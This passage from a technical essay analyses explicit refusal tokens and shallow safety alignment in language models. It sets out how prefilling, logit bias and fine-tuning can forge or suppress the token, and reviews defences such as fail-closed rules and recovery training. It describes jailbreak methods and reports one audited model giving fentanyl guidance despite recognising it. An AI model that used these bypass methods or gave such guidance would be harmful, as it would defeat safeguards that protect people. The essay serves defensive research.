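4. When the token fails, the system answers.

If all four premises hold, an attacker who defeats the token gets a harmful answer without having to defeat anything else. Premises 1, 3 and 4 describe the structure of the system, and together they make the token a single point of failure. Premise 2 adds that somebody can exploit it. Even if premise 2 is false, the token could still fail by accident, for example because the model misjudges a request.

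A little probability shows how the premises combine. For a harmful request, let $F$ be the event that the token fails, $N$ that no other safeguard intervenes, and $A$ that the system then answers. The probability of a harmful answer by this route is

$$P(F, N, A) = P(F)\,P(N \mid F)\,P(A \mid F, N)$$

Suppose an attacker can make the token fail on 90% of attempts, the other safeguards miss 20% of the resulting replies, and the system releases whatever they miss. The attack then succeeds on $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 18\%$ of attempts. The token is a single point of failure in the strict sense when the other safeguards miss every resulting reply and the system releases them all, because the attack then succeeds exactly as often as the token fails.

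The middle factor, the chance that the other safeguards miss a reply *given that the token has already failed*, is easy to underestimate because wording that misleads the model may also mislead a filter. A filter that misses 5% of harmful replies in ordinary testing could miss a far larger share of those that occur after the token fails.

Defences differ in which premise they make false. Repeated checks make premise 1 false, because the decision no longer depends on one token in one position. Li and Kim's recomputed label and the red flag token both use repeated checks. But premise 1 still partly holds if every check uses the same vocabulary entry, because an attacker who can lower that entry's logit at every step disables all the checks together.

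A provider can make premise 2 false by restricting access. It can reject prefilled replies, remove logit bias and stop selling fine-tuning, as several have done. These restrictions don't change the model, so they offer no protection when the same weights are available for download. Attackers can also still choose how to word their requests.

A second safeguard makes premise 3 false. It can be outside the model, such as a filter on the finished reply, or inside it. Some developers train models on recovery examples, in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Even ordinary training can leave a model able to refuse without the token. Jain and colleagues' single-token model still refused most unsafe prompts with its refuse token switched off, so premise 3 was false for those prompts. The prompts were plain requests, though, not jailbreaks designed to defeat the remaining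 refusals.

A fail-closed rule denies premise 4, but only for some kinds of failure.

### Missing, forged, suppressed or unread

Suppose a provider's software uses the token at the start of each reply to decide whether to release the reply. Under a fail-open rule, the software blocks the reply if the refuse token appears and releases it otherwise. Under a fail-closed rule, it releases the reply only if the respond token comes first and no refuse token accompanies it. The two rules give the same results as long as the model starts every reply with exactly one of the two tokens, but they can differ when it fails to do so.

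The table shows what happens to a harmful reply that should have been blocked, assuming that no other safeguard catches it.

| What goes wrong | Fail-open: block if the refuse token appears | Fail-closed: release only if a valid respond token appears |
|---|---|---|
| Missing: the reply has neither token | Released | Blocked |
| Forged: an attacker supplies a respond token | Released | Released |
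| Suppressed: the refuse token cannot appear, and the respond token takes its place | Released | Released |
| Suppressed: the refuse token cannot appear, and an ordinary word takes its place | Released | Blocked |
| Unread: the program that reads the token crashes | Released | Blocked |

Under the fail-closed rule, the software blocks a reply if the decision token is missing, as it would be if an attacker prefilled the reply with ordinary words and the model never produced the token. A crash has the same effect, provided that the software that sends replies waits for approval. If it sends every reply it hasn't been told to stop, the system is fail-open despite the rule.

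Neither rule protects against forgery. A respond token placed by an attacker is the same vocabulary entry as one chosen by the model, so the software that reads it accepts it as valid. Both rules apply only when the software detects a failure, and here it detects none.

Suppressing the refuse token usually has the effect of forgery, not absence, because the model emits the respond token instead. Suppose the model gives the refuse token a probability of 0.98, the respond token 0.019 and everything else together 0.001. If a logit bias rules out the refuse token, softmax divides all the probability among the others in the same proportions. The respond token then has $0.019 / 0.02 = 95\%$, and the fail-closed rule blocks only the remaining 5%, where neither token is chosen. Training the model to use exactly two tokens makes this worse, because removing one makes the other the most likely replacement.

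A provider could make forgery harder by checking where the token came from. It can tell which tokens a developer supplied and which ones the model sampled, so it could accept a respond token only if the model sampled it without logit bias. That would stop forgery by prefilling or logit bias. It would not help when a request's wording or fine-tuning leads the model to misjudge the request and choose the respond token, because that token would still pass the check. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine can delete the check.

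### The price of failing closed

The fail-closed rule also blocks harmless replies that are missing their token. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, 1% of them harmful, and the token goes missing at random from 0.2% of replies. The rule would then block about 198 replies to harmless requests each day and about 2 replies to harmful ones.

The fail-closed rule's trade-off looks much better once attackers are involved, because they make the token go missing on harmful requests. If 500 of the day's harmful requests arrive with a prefilled opening that displaces the token, the rule stops those as well without blocking any more harmless replies. The rule's value therefore depends heavily on whether the service lets anyone displace the token.

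The software could also run the model again when the token is missing. If the losses are random and independent, a second attempt would reduce the 200 missing tokens a day to fewer than one. But an attacker would also get a second attempt, and so another chance that the model samples the respond token.

Training a model to be more cautious in general can make it refuse far more harmless requests than a fail-closed rule would. In tests by Coalson and Hong, extra refusal training cut the average attack success rate on Llama-2-7B from 14.2% to 2.2%, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 72% to 30%. A fail-closed rule leaves most of the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged if the token is rarely missing.

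One drawback is delay, which depends on where the token is. If it comes at the start of the reply, the software has to hold back only that token before it can begin showing text. If the indicator comes at the end, as in STShield, the software has to hold back the entire reply, and the user loses the word-by-word display that most chat services offer.

The largest drawback of failing closed is lost availability. A reader that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. At 100,000 requests a day, about 36,500 requests would arrive during those hours, about 365 of them harmful. A fail-closed service would answer none of them, while a fail-open service would answer them all without reading the token. Anyone who found a way to crash the reader could shut down a fail-closed service for everybody. The reader would be a single point of failure in SNIA's sense, even though its crash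 never released a harmful answer. NIST also counts degraded performance as a form of failure, and leaves designers to weigh it against the harm they want to prevent. A provider can run a second reader as a backup, but if both run the same program, the input that crashes one will probably crash the other.

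## Ordinary refusals already depend on the first few tokens

An explicit safety token creates a new weak point only if ordinary refusals don't already have the same one. Some evidence that they do comes from a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, which introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The researchers gave two chat models the harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

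These rigid openings could be just a matter of style, so Qi and colleagues tested whether they affect what follows. They forced the base versions of both models to start with the same kinds of phrases.

### What a refusal phrase does to a base model

The table shows how often the two base models went on to give a harmful answer.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
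| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no forced opening, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers in 0% of cases for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma. The base models were therefore about as safe as the trained ones when they opened with the best phrase, without any change to their weights. Qi and colleagues' explanation is that text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to grant the request, and base models learn this pattern from their training text.

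The exact phrase matters. A base model whose reply begins with "I cannot" can still go on to give a harmful answer, though this is less likely with the longer phrases. In the first version of the paper, Qi and colleagues wrote that "I cannot fulfill" is enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned one. That is roughly true of Gemma, where the base model gives harmful answers 2.7% of the time and the aligned model 2.1%. It is less true of Llama, where the rates are 5.4% and 0%.

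The experiment suggests that plain refusal words partly control whether a model refuses. The most effective phrase lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers by 66.5 percentage points, whereas switching off Jain and colleagues' refuse token lowered refusals of unsafe prompts by 27 points. The models and prompts differ too much for a close comparison, but ordinary words can control a reply at least as strongly as a purpose-built token.

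A base model can continue "I cannot" as a refusal because its training data contains many refusals. A newly added refuse token doesn't appear in that data, so its control over the reply comes entirely from the later training that links the two.

### Where safety training changes the model

Qi and colleagues use an extreme example to show how a model can look safe without much having changed. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. Suppose training makes the first token impossible but leaves the rest certain once that token is in place:

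$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\,P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

The model never produces this answer by itself, so it passes any test that only samples its replies. But the second factor is still 1, so anyone who can supply $h_1$ gets the whole answer.

The same happens in a milder case, where a base model gives an answer's first token a probability of 0.5 and the rest of the answer, given that token, a probability of 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.4. If training lowers only the first probability to 0.001, the answer becomes 500 times less likely, but the rest still has a probability of 0.8 after that token.

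To see how close real models come to this, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions. They measured the KL divergence between each safety-trained model and its base model at every position in those answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

As Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence shows that two models differ, but not which of them is safer. The early difference also need not come from safety training, because chat training changes how a model opens harmless answers too. According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Google's Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability on a single first token even for school maths problems, while the base version spreads it more widely. Forcing the chat version to start with a less likely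 token hardly changed how often it got the answer right. The refusal-phrase experiment is therefore better evidence than the KL curves, because there the opening did change the result.

### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, who don't naturally start explaining a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one. If a harmful opening has a probability of 0.001, training can penalize what follows in only about one of every 1,000 sampled replies.

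*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) calls the same feature of the data "refusal position bias" and adds that a model trained this way has to decide whether to refuse from the request alone, without seeing where its reply is heading. Data for preference training can have a similar bias. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate project from the one on shallow safety alignment, that the signal distinguishing the preferred reply is often concentrated in its early tokens.

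Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether refusals have to open this way. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and moved or removed the sentence that states the refusal. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and on XSTest's safe prompts:

| Refusal statement in the training replies | Harmful requests answered | Safe prompts answered |
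|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 2% | 39% |
| In the middle | 3% | 58% |
| At the end | 2% | 60% |
| Absent, with only the reasons given | 2% | 71% |

On a second set of harmful requests, the reasons-only model did slightly worse, answering 6% of them, while the model trained on opening refusals answered 2%. Overall, though, a model can decline harmful requests without learning to open with "I'm sorry", and it makes fewer mistakes on harmless ones. For example, when asked how to blow up a balloon, the reasons-only model gave instructions, while the model trained on opening refusals declined.

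This does not show that a model can refuse without relying on its opening words. The reasons-only model's reply to a question about how to blow up a house began with a statement that doing so is highly illegal and dangerous. That opening also determines what kind of reply will follow. Kim and Kim changed the opening words, but may not have changed how much the rest of the reply depends on them.

### Why later tokens learn less

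Other researchers look for the cause in how training adjusts the model's weights. Each weight changes according to a gradient, which measures how the model's error would respond to a small change in that weight. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that early tokens get stronger gradients, first because their errors reach the weights through shorter chains of dependencies, and second because they influence every later prediction, so weights that matter at the start collect gradient from many parts of the error. The first reason is doubtful for a transformer, the type of network behind these models, because every position passes through the same number of layers.

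Much of their evidence comes from comparing finished models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the chat model and its base falls from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. Bach and colleagues also count base-favoured tokens, which have a higher probability under the base model than under the chat model. They interpret base-favoured tokens at later positions as preferences that safety training failed to remove. In harmful contexts, the count falls from about 45 at the first positions to 35 after position 15.

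These counts are weak evidence. Probabilities add up to one, so any difference between two models means the base model favours some tokens. The count was highest where training had changed the model most. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may not come from safety training.

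An intervention on the Llama 3.1 chat model is more convincing. At each step, the software lowered the logit of every base-favoured token in proportion to the gap between the two models:

$$z_v' = z_v^{\text{chat}} - \alpha\,(z_v^{\text{base}} - z_v^{\text{chat}})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The success rate of an attack that fixes the first four tokens of the reply fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Since the penalty only exaggerates existing differences, safety training had apparently moved the later tokens in a safer direction, but not far enough to change the outcome. That fits the idea of incomplete learning, but the result would be the same if something other than weak gradients had caused the shortfall.

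Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a reason that follows more directly from the training formula. In supervised fine-tuning, if the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the error is $-\ln p$. The gradient for that token's logit $z$ is then

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

so the upward push on the logit has size $1-p$. Suppose a base model reads a harmful request and gives the opening word "I" a probability of 0.02. The push is 0.98. Once the refusal has reached "I cannot fulfill your", the same model might already give "request" a probability of 0.95, and the push is only 0.05. Training on the complete refusal therefore mostly teaches the model to begin one.

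Lyu and colleagues prove that a trained model's predictions for later tokens stay close to the base model's if the base model already gives those tokens a probability near 1 and the training steps are small enough. They checked the probability condition on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, the average training push on later tokens is half its maximum, so the effect is still present but much weaker than in the theorem. The probability rose for harmful answers as well as refusals, which helps explain why a harmful opening tends to continue.

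For training that penalises the harm in a whole reply, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a related result. Let $h_t$ be the reply's expected harm given its first $t$ tokens. The harm information at position $t$ is the average squared change that token $t$ makes to this expectation:

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big]$$

The toy model opens with "Sorry" 88% of the time and "Yes" 12% of the time. If "Sorry" always leads to a harmless reply and "Yes" to a harmful one, the expected harm is 0.12 before the first token and either 0 or 1 after it. This gives $I_1 = 0.88 \times 0.12^2 + 0.12 \times 0.88^2 \approx 0.106$, and every later $I_t$ is zero. Young shows that the gradient at position $t$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, so the penalty for harm produces no gradient at any token after the first. On this account, shallow alignment is the best solution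 to the standard training objective, and more data or better optimisation won't deepen it.

In real replies, however, a model that opens with "Yes" sometimes still refuses, so later tokens carry some harm information. All positions also share the same weights, so training that targets the opening can accidentally change later tokens. Young predicts that these changes would raise the KL divergence late in a reply without making the model more likely to return to a refusal. The paper's argument is purely mathematical, so this prediction still needs to be tested by measuring both the late KL divergence and how often the model returns to a refusal, on the same model.

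### Newer models and deeper training

Newer open models still have this problem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), another version of Bach and colleagues' paper, reports how often four chat models gave harmful answers after a forced opening. The rate was 23.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the oldest of the four, 90.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 85.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and 96.1% for its Qwen 3 8B. All four are small by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest closed models.

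Different training can extend the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Unlike KL divergence, this measure shows whether a token became more or less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. The curriculum also made the models more resistant to forced openings. If the logarithms are natural, a reduction of 3.3 makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model. So even the baseline training affected tokens well past the opening, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Young's theorem.

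Models that reason before answering may also be less shallow. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains such a model to reason about safety, and reports a KL divergence from the base model that stays high throughout its replies on safety prompts and very low on general ones. (Some researchers use "shallow" in another sense. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, apply it to models that reject harmful requests without understanding why they are harmful. A model could have that problem however far into the reply its training reaches.)

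A model that continues a harmful reply may still represent the harm in its hidden states. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted the template tokens that open the assistant's turn at various points in replies and examined the model's hidden states at those tokens. The later the tokens appeared in the reply, the more clearly their hidden states separated harmful text from harmless text. The model therefore has the information it needs to refuse late in a reply, even when ordinary training has not taught it to act on that information.

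### What an explicit token adds

The first premise of the argument against safety tokens was that one token carries the decision to refuse or answer. In many ordinary chat models, that decision already depends largely on a short opening phrase, such as "I cannot". A refusal token turns this existing weak point into an explicit token in a fixed position. The fair comparison is with a model that depends on such a phrase, since standard training does not produce models that spread the decision evenly over the whole reply.

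*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the opening's influence on the rest of the response to improve safety. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision label, COMPLY or REFUSE, and then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its label matches whether the conversation is known to be harmful or harmless. The label may take more than one token, but it works as an explicit safety token because it only states a verdict. Against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, this training raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen 3 8B. Wrongful refusals on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

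Ma and colleagues then overwrote the label on 104 attack conversations. Before reinforcement learning, when the models used the format only because they were instructed to, forcing REFUSE made every reply safe. This reproduces the refusal-phrase experiment with a label in place of the phrase. Forcing COMPLY sharply reduced safety. After training, forcing COMPLY reduced safety much less, and one version of the Llama model stayed about as safe as when it chose its own label. Training with an explicit decision can therefore also make replies safer when the label is wrong.

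Ma and colleagues found that the effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the label and fades during the reply. The critical stretch of tokens is therefore longer than before but still comes early. This supports a more modest claim than their conclusion that the design removes the single point of attack created by shallow alignment. They also assume that an attacker controls only the user's messages and cannot write part of the reply.

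The main objection to an explicit refuse token is that it makes the weak point easier to find and target. An ordinary opening word gives some protection because it has other uses. "I" begins many helpful answers as well as refusals, so suppressing it also interferes with those answers, and the model can still refuse with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". A refuse token has a single vocabulary entry and no other use, so an attacker can suppress it without affecting helpful answers. In an open model, the entry is listed in the files that come with the weights.

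However, Gu and colleagues' test with 50 harmful queries showed that the weak point was never difficult to find. An attacker who replaces the whole opening of a response doesn't even need to know how the model would have refused. Putting the decision in one explicit token therefore helps this attacker less than it helps one who changes the probability of a single token.

A refuse token could also make the rest of a reply depend more on its opening words. Lyu and colleagues reason that training teaches a model little about words it can already predict. If a refuse token precedes every refusal in the training data, the model can easily predict "I cannot" from it, so the token may receive much of the training signal that would otherwise go to those words. The effect was far from complete in Jain and colleagues' model, which still refused most unsafe prompts after a forced respond token. A direct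 test would train the same model on the same refusals with and without the token, then force the same harmful opening on both versions.

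## Forcing the opening of the reply

Premise 2 was that an attacker can set the safety token, suppress it or retrain the model that produces it. Prefilling is the most direct way to set it. The attacker writes the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and the model continues from there. Without prefilling, the model would have to produce those tokens itself, so the probability of the whole answer is

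$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_{\le k} \mid x)\,P(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Here $h_{\le k}$ is the opening and $h_{>k}$ is the rest. Prefilling removes the first factor, which makes the answer $1/P(h_{\le k} \mid x)$ times more likely. An attacker therefore gains more from prefilling when a model's safety depends more on making harmful openings rare. For example, if safety training has cut the opening's probability to one in a thousand, prefilling makes the answer a thousand times more likely.

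A jailbreak that works through wording changes the request $x$ and may lead the model to classify it as harmless. Prefilling leaves $x$ unchanged and supplies the first tokens of the reply. The model may still give a refusal a probability of 0.98 at the first position, but the software never samples a token there, so the attacker bypasses the decision.

Qi and colleagues forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin its replies with the first tokens of harmful answers they had collected for HEx-PHI. The model gave no harmful answers without an attack. It gave them in 42.1% of cases with five forced tokens and in 57.0% with 40, so most of the increase came from the first five tokens. Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of replies stayed harmless.

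Models that don't refuse at the start of a reply rarely refuse later on their own. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* tested two Llama 3 chat models on 800 queries from six kinds of attack and recorded where refusals began. The smaller model began 478 refusals within the first five tokens and 2 later. The larger began 441 within the first five and 2 later.

The success rate of prefilling depends on the model and on how success is measured. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports results on AdvBench with six forced tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 73.1% when measured by searching the replies for refusal phrases, but 22.9% when measured by a trained judge model. For Vicuna-7B, both methods gave about 92%. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave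 and Pelrine, 2026) reports that prefilling was consistently effective against all major current open-weight models, though some reasoning models were partially resistant.

### When the first token is a refusal token

In Jain and colleagues' design, an attacker who controls the first position of the reply can write the respond token there. This alone is a fairly weak attack, since their model still refused most unsafe prompts after that token. Adding the opening of a harmful answer after the token would probably be more effective, since such openings work on models without the token.

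A provider can strip special tokens from any text that a developer supplies, leaving only ordinary words. But if the software puts those words at the start of the reply, the decision token is missing, and the model continues from an opening that contains no decision. Stripping therefore helps only if the software also reserves the first position for the token the model chooses and inserts the developer's words after it. If the model chose to refuse and the developer's words begin a harmful answer, the model has to continue from two conflicting signals. Jain and colleagues' training replies pair each token with matching text, so only an experiment could show which signal the model would follow.

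It is simpler to read the model's decision before accepting the forced text. When a model processes a prefilled reply, it computes predictions at every position, including the one right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That prediction depends only on the text before it, so the forced opening can't affect it. The software can read $p(\text{refuse} \mid C(x))$ from that prediction with almost no extra computation and reject the prefilled text if the probability exceeds the threshold $T$. With a refusal probability of 0.98 and a threshold of 0.5, the service would refuse no matter what the developer had written next.

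An explicit token is an advantage here because the provider needs only one number to tell whether the model would refuse. With an ordinary opening such as "I", the provider would have to let the model write several tokens of its own and then judge whether they amount to a refusal.

However, this check can miss a request that looks harmless by itself and becomes harmful only in combination with the forced text. The probability at the first position can't reflect that combination, so the provider would need a second check on the request and the opening together.

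The model may also notice that someone else wrote part of its reply. In the UK AI Security Institute study *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted text that contradicted models' usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised such text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false positives. Models also often drifted back towards their usual answer without mentioning the insertion. Style mismatches mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while preference mismatches mainly affected whether they drifted back. The main tests concerned preferences, not harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals. The results are also less encouraging for a refusal token than for longer text, because a single respond token has no style that the model could recognise as foreign.

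### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' repair is meant to make the rest of a harmful answer unlikely even after an attacker forces its opening. In the equation above, it lowers the second factor. They built 256 recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $s$. They train the model to continue with the refusal when given the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. The resulting text switches from a harmful answer to a refusal partway through, a pattern that ordinary training data lacks.

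The training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P_\theta(s \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the examples. The harmful words appear only to the right of the bar, as something already in the context, so the model does not learn to write them. Half the time $k$ is zero and the example is an ordinary refusal. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100.

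The second term protects the model's other abilities by training it to answer harmless requests as it did before. Here $x'$ is a harmless instruction from the public Alpaca collection, and $y'$ is the original model's reply. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives this term four times the weight of the first. They applied the training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat because Meta had not published the model's full safety training.

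The table gives attack success rates before and after. Besides prefilling, it covers two attacks in which the model writes the whole reply. One adds an optimised string to the request, and the other varies the sampling settings until the model gives a harmful answer.

| Attack | Test set | Original model | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 forced tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% |
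| 20 forced tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 forced tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

This is a large effect for so few examples. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its replies with those of an older OpenAI model, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, as expected if the training had affected tokens deeper in the reply.

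The improvement on the other two attacks supports the idea that all three exploit the same weakness. An optimised string is usually chosen to make the model likely to open with an agreement, and repeated sampling can produce such an opening by chance. Both attacks raise the first factor in the equation, while recovery training lowers the second. The optimised string was still the most successful attack on the repaired model, possibly because it stays in the context while the model writes the rest of the reply and can influence later tokens too.

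The protection offered by a 4.5% success rate depends on how the successes are distributed across requests. If every request had a 4.5% chance of success on each try, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed about 37% of the time. If the same few requests succeed every time, retrying doesn't help. The success rate also rose gradually with the length of the opening, and Qi and colleagues tested openings of only up to 40 tokens, well short of the 100 used in training.

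*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* argues that recovery examples alone are too weak against some attacks, such as one that disguises a request as a programming task. Each example contains only one switch from harmful text to refusal. Its method therefore adds a second term, which trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position $t$ of the harmful answer:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \ln P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

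A 200-token answer then gives the model 200 training examples of when to stop. (The red flag token applies a similar idea with a special token instead of "sorry".) The training used 3,000 harmful instructions, while Qi and colleagues used 256. On Llama 3 70B, the success rate of the programming attack fell from 86.0% with ordinary safety training to 21.5%. The success rate of a second attack, which removes the chat template so that the model treats the request as text to complete, fell from 95.0% to 4.0%. The second attack matters for refusal tokens because it removes the marker after which the model has learned to place one.

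A developer could combine recovery examples with a refusal token by training the model to refuse even after a respond token and a harmful opening. The attacker could still set the token, so premise 2 would remain true, but the model would often refuse anyway, so premise 3 would often be false. Switching the token to "respond" would also have less effect for the operator, at least on harmful requests.

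### Adding defences around the model

Xue and colleagues tried to get the same effect without training. They placed sample exchanges before the request, in which the reply begins by agreeing and then refuses after a word such as "however". On AdvBench, using the phrase search, this reduced the success rate of a six-token opening on Vicuna-13B from 90.4% to 4.6%. Samples with ordinary refusals left it at 91.0%, which suggests that the samples need to include the turn from agreement to refusal. On Mistral 7B, the rate fell only from 92.5% to 60.8%. The method also made most of the models refuse more harmless queries, regardless of model size. It works only if the attacker can't remove the samples, so a provider would have to insert them where developers can't remove them.

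*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines recovery training with a classifier that decides how much protection each request needs. The classifier reads the model's last hidden layer and produces two probabilities, $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{safe}}$. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{safe}}$ by more than a margin $\delta$, the system sends a fixed refusal. If $p_{\text{safe}}$ is larger by more than $\delta$, a copy of the model trained with Qi and colleagues' recipe writes the answer.

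When the two probabilities are close, the software compares the original model's next-token predictions with those of the recovery-trained copy at each step. If the predictions are similar, it blends them. If they differ sharply, which may mean that a forced opening is making the original model more likely to give a harmful answer, it uses the copy's most likely token.

The classifier reliably separated ordinary tasks from openly harmful requests, but it often labelled prefilled attacks as benign or uncertain, apparently because the forced text made harmful requests look safer. This is another reason to read a refusal token's probability before the forced text begins. It also explains why Fang and colleagues send even seemingly benign requests to the recovery-trained copy.

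These are the success rates of prefilling on Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Defence | 10 forced tokens | 20 forced tokens | 40 forced tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% |
| Recovery-trained copy for every request | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Step-by-step comparison for every request | 5.8% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Full system | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

Against prefilling, the recovery-trained copy did better alone than the full system, probably because blending restores some of the original model's influence. The attack's success rate against the copy stayed flat from 10 to 40 prefilled tokens, so on this model the copy's protection did not fade over that range. The full system's additional parts helped against other jailbreaks. One that wraps the request in nested fictional scenes succeeded 6.6% of the time against the copy alone and never against the full system.

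Without any defence, longer openings worked slightly less well than shorter ones on Llama 3, but better on Llama 2. A longer opening commits the model further, but it also gives the model more evidence of harm, as the hidden states in *Any-Depth Alignment* showed. The balance between these effects may differ by model.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model can settle whether to refuse before it starts the visible answer. If $z$ is the private reasoning, the probability of the reasoning and the answer together is

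$$P(z, y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

When a model reasons before it answers, it may already have concluded that the request is harmful by the time it reaches the first token of the visible answer. Forcing that token leaves the conclusion in the context, where it can still influence the reply. An attacker therefore does better to control the reasoning $z$ too, either by making it empty or by writing it.

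Prefilling leaves $z$ empty in many systems, because the chat template closes the reasoning block before the model continues. In 2025, Anthropic allowed prefilling only when extended thinking, its name for the reasoning stage, was off. A developer who forced the opening of Claude's reply therefore also lost any protection its reasoning might have provided.

Reasoning before the reply can make a model less likely to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated audit in which the model complied with such requests more often when extended thinking was switched off or the effort setting was lowered. Neither change forces the opening of the reply, so these results show the effect of losing the reasoning separately from the effect of prefilling. However, reasoning did not always prevent compliance. In one case, the model identified a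 product as fentanyl in its reasoning and still gave detailed guidance on making it.

A different kind of attack is to write the model's reasoning for it. If an interface accepts reasoning from a developer, as DeepSeek's test version does, the developer can supply a passage in which the model judges the request acceptable. This amounts to forging a respond token and attaching a justification.

A provider can prevent this by accepting only reasoning that its own model wrote. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a similar system. In long conversations, the developer's software sends earlier reasoning back to the company with each new message. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, the interface returns an error if the developer has changed the system prompt, the tools or any message that came before a piece of reasoning. The reasoning also works only in the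 account that produced it or one linked to it. A developer therefore can't take a favourable assessment of one request and attach it to another. Claude Fable 5.1 applies the check by default only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

A provider could protect a refusal token in the same way, by accepting a respond token only if the model generated it for that request.

### Which services still accept a forced opening

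Anthropic has gone furthest in withdrawing prefilling. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, was its first general model without it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed on June 9, and developers also can't switch off reasoning on either model. On October 7, Anthropic extended the change to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, and warned that code written to prefill replies on Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on it.

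Anthropic is also retiring the older Claude models that accept prefilling. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow on November 30. Mistral AI, DeepSeek and some other providers still offer prefilling.

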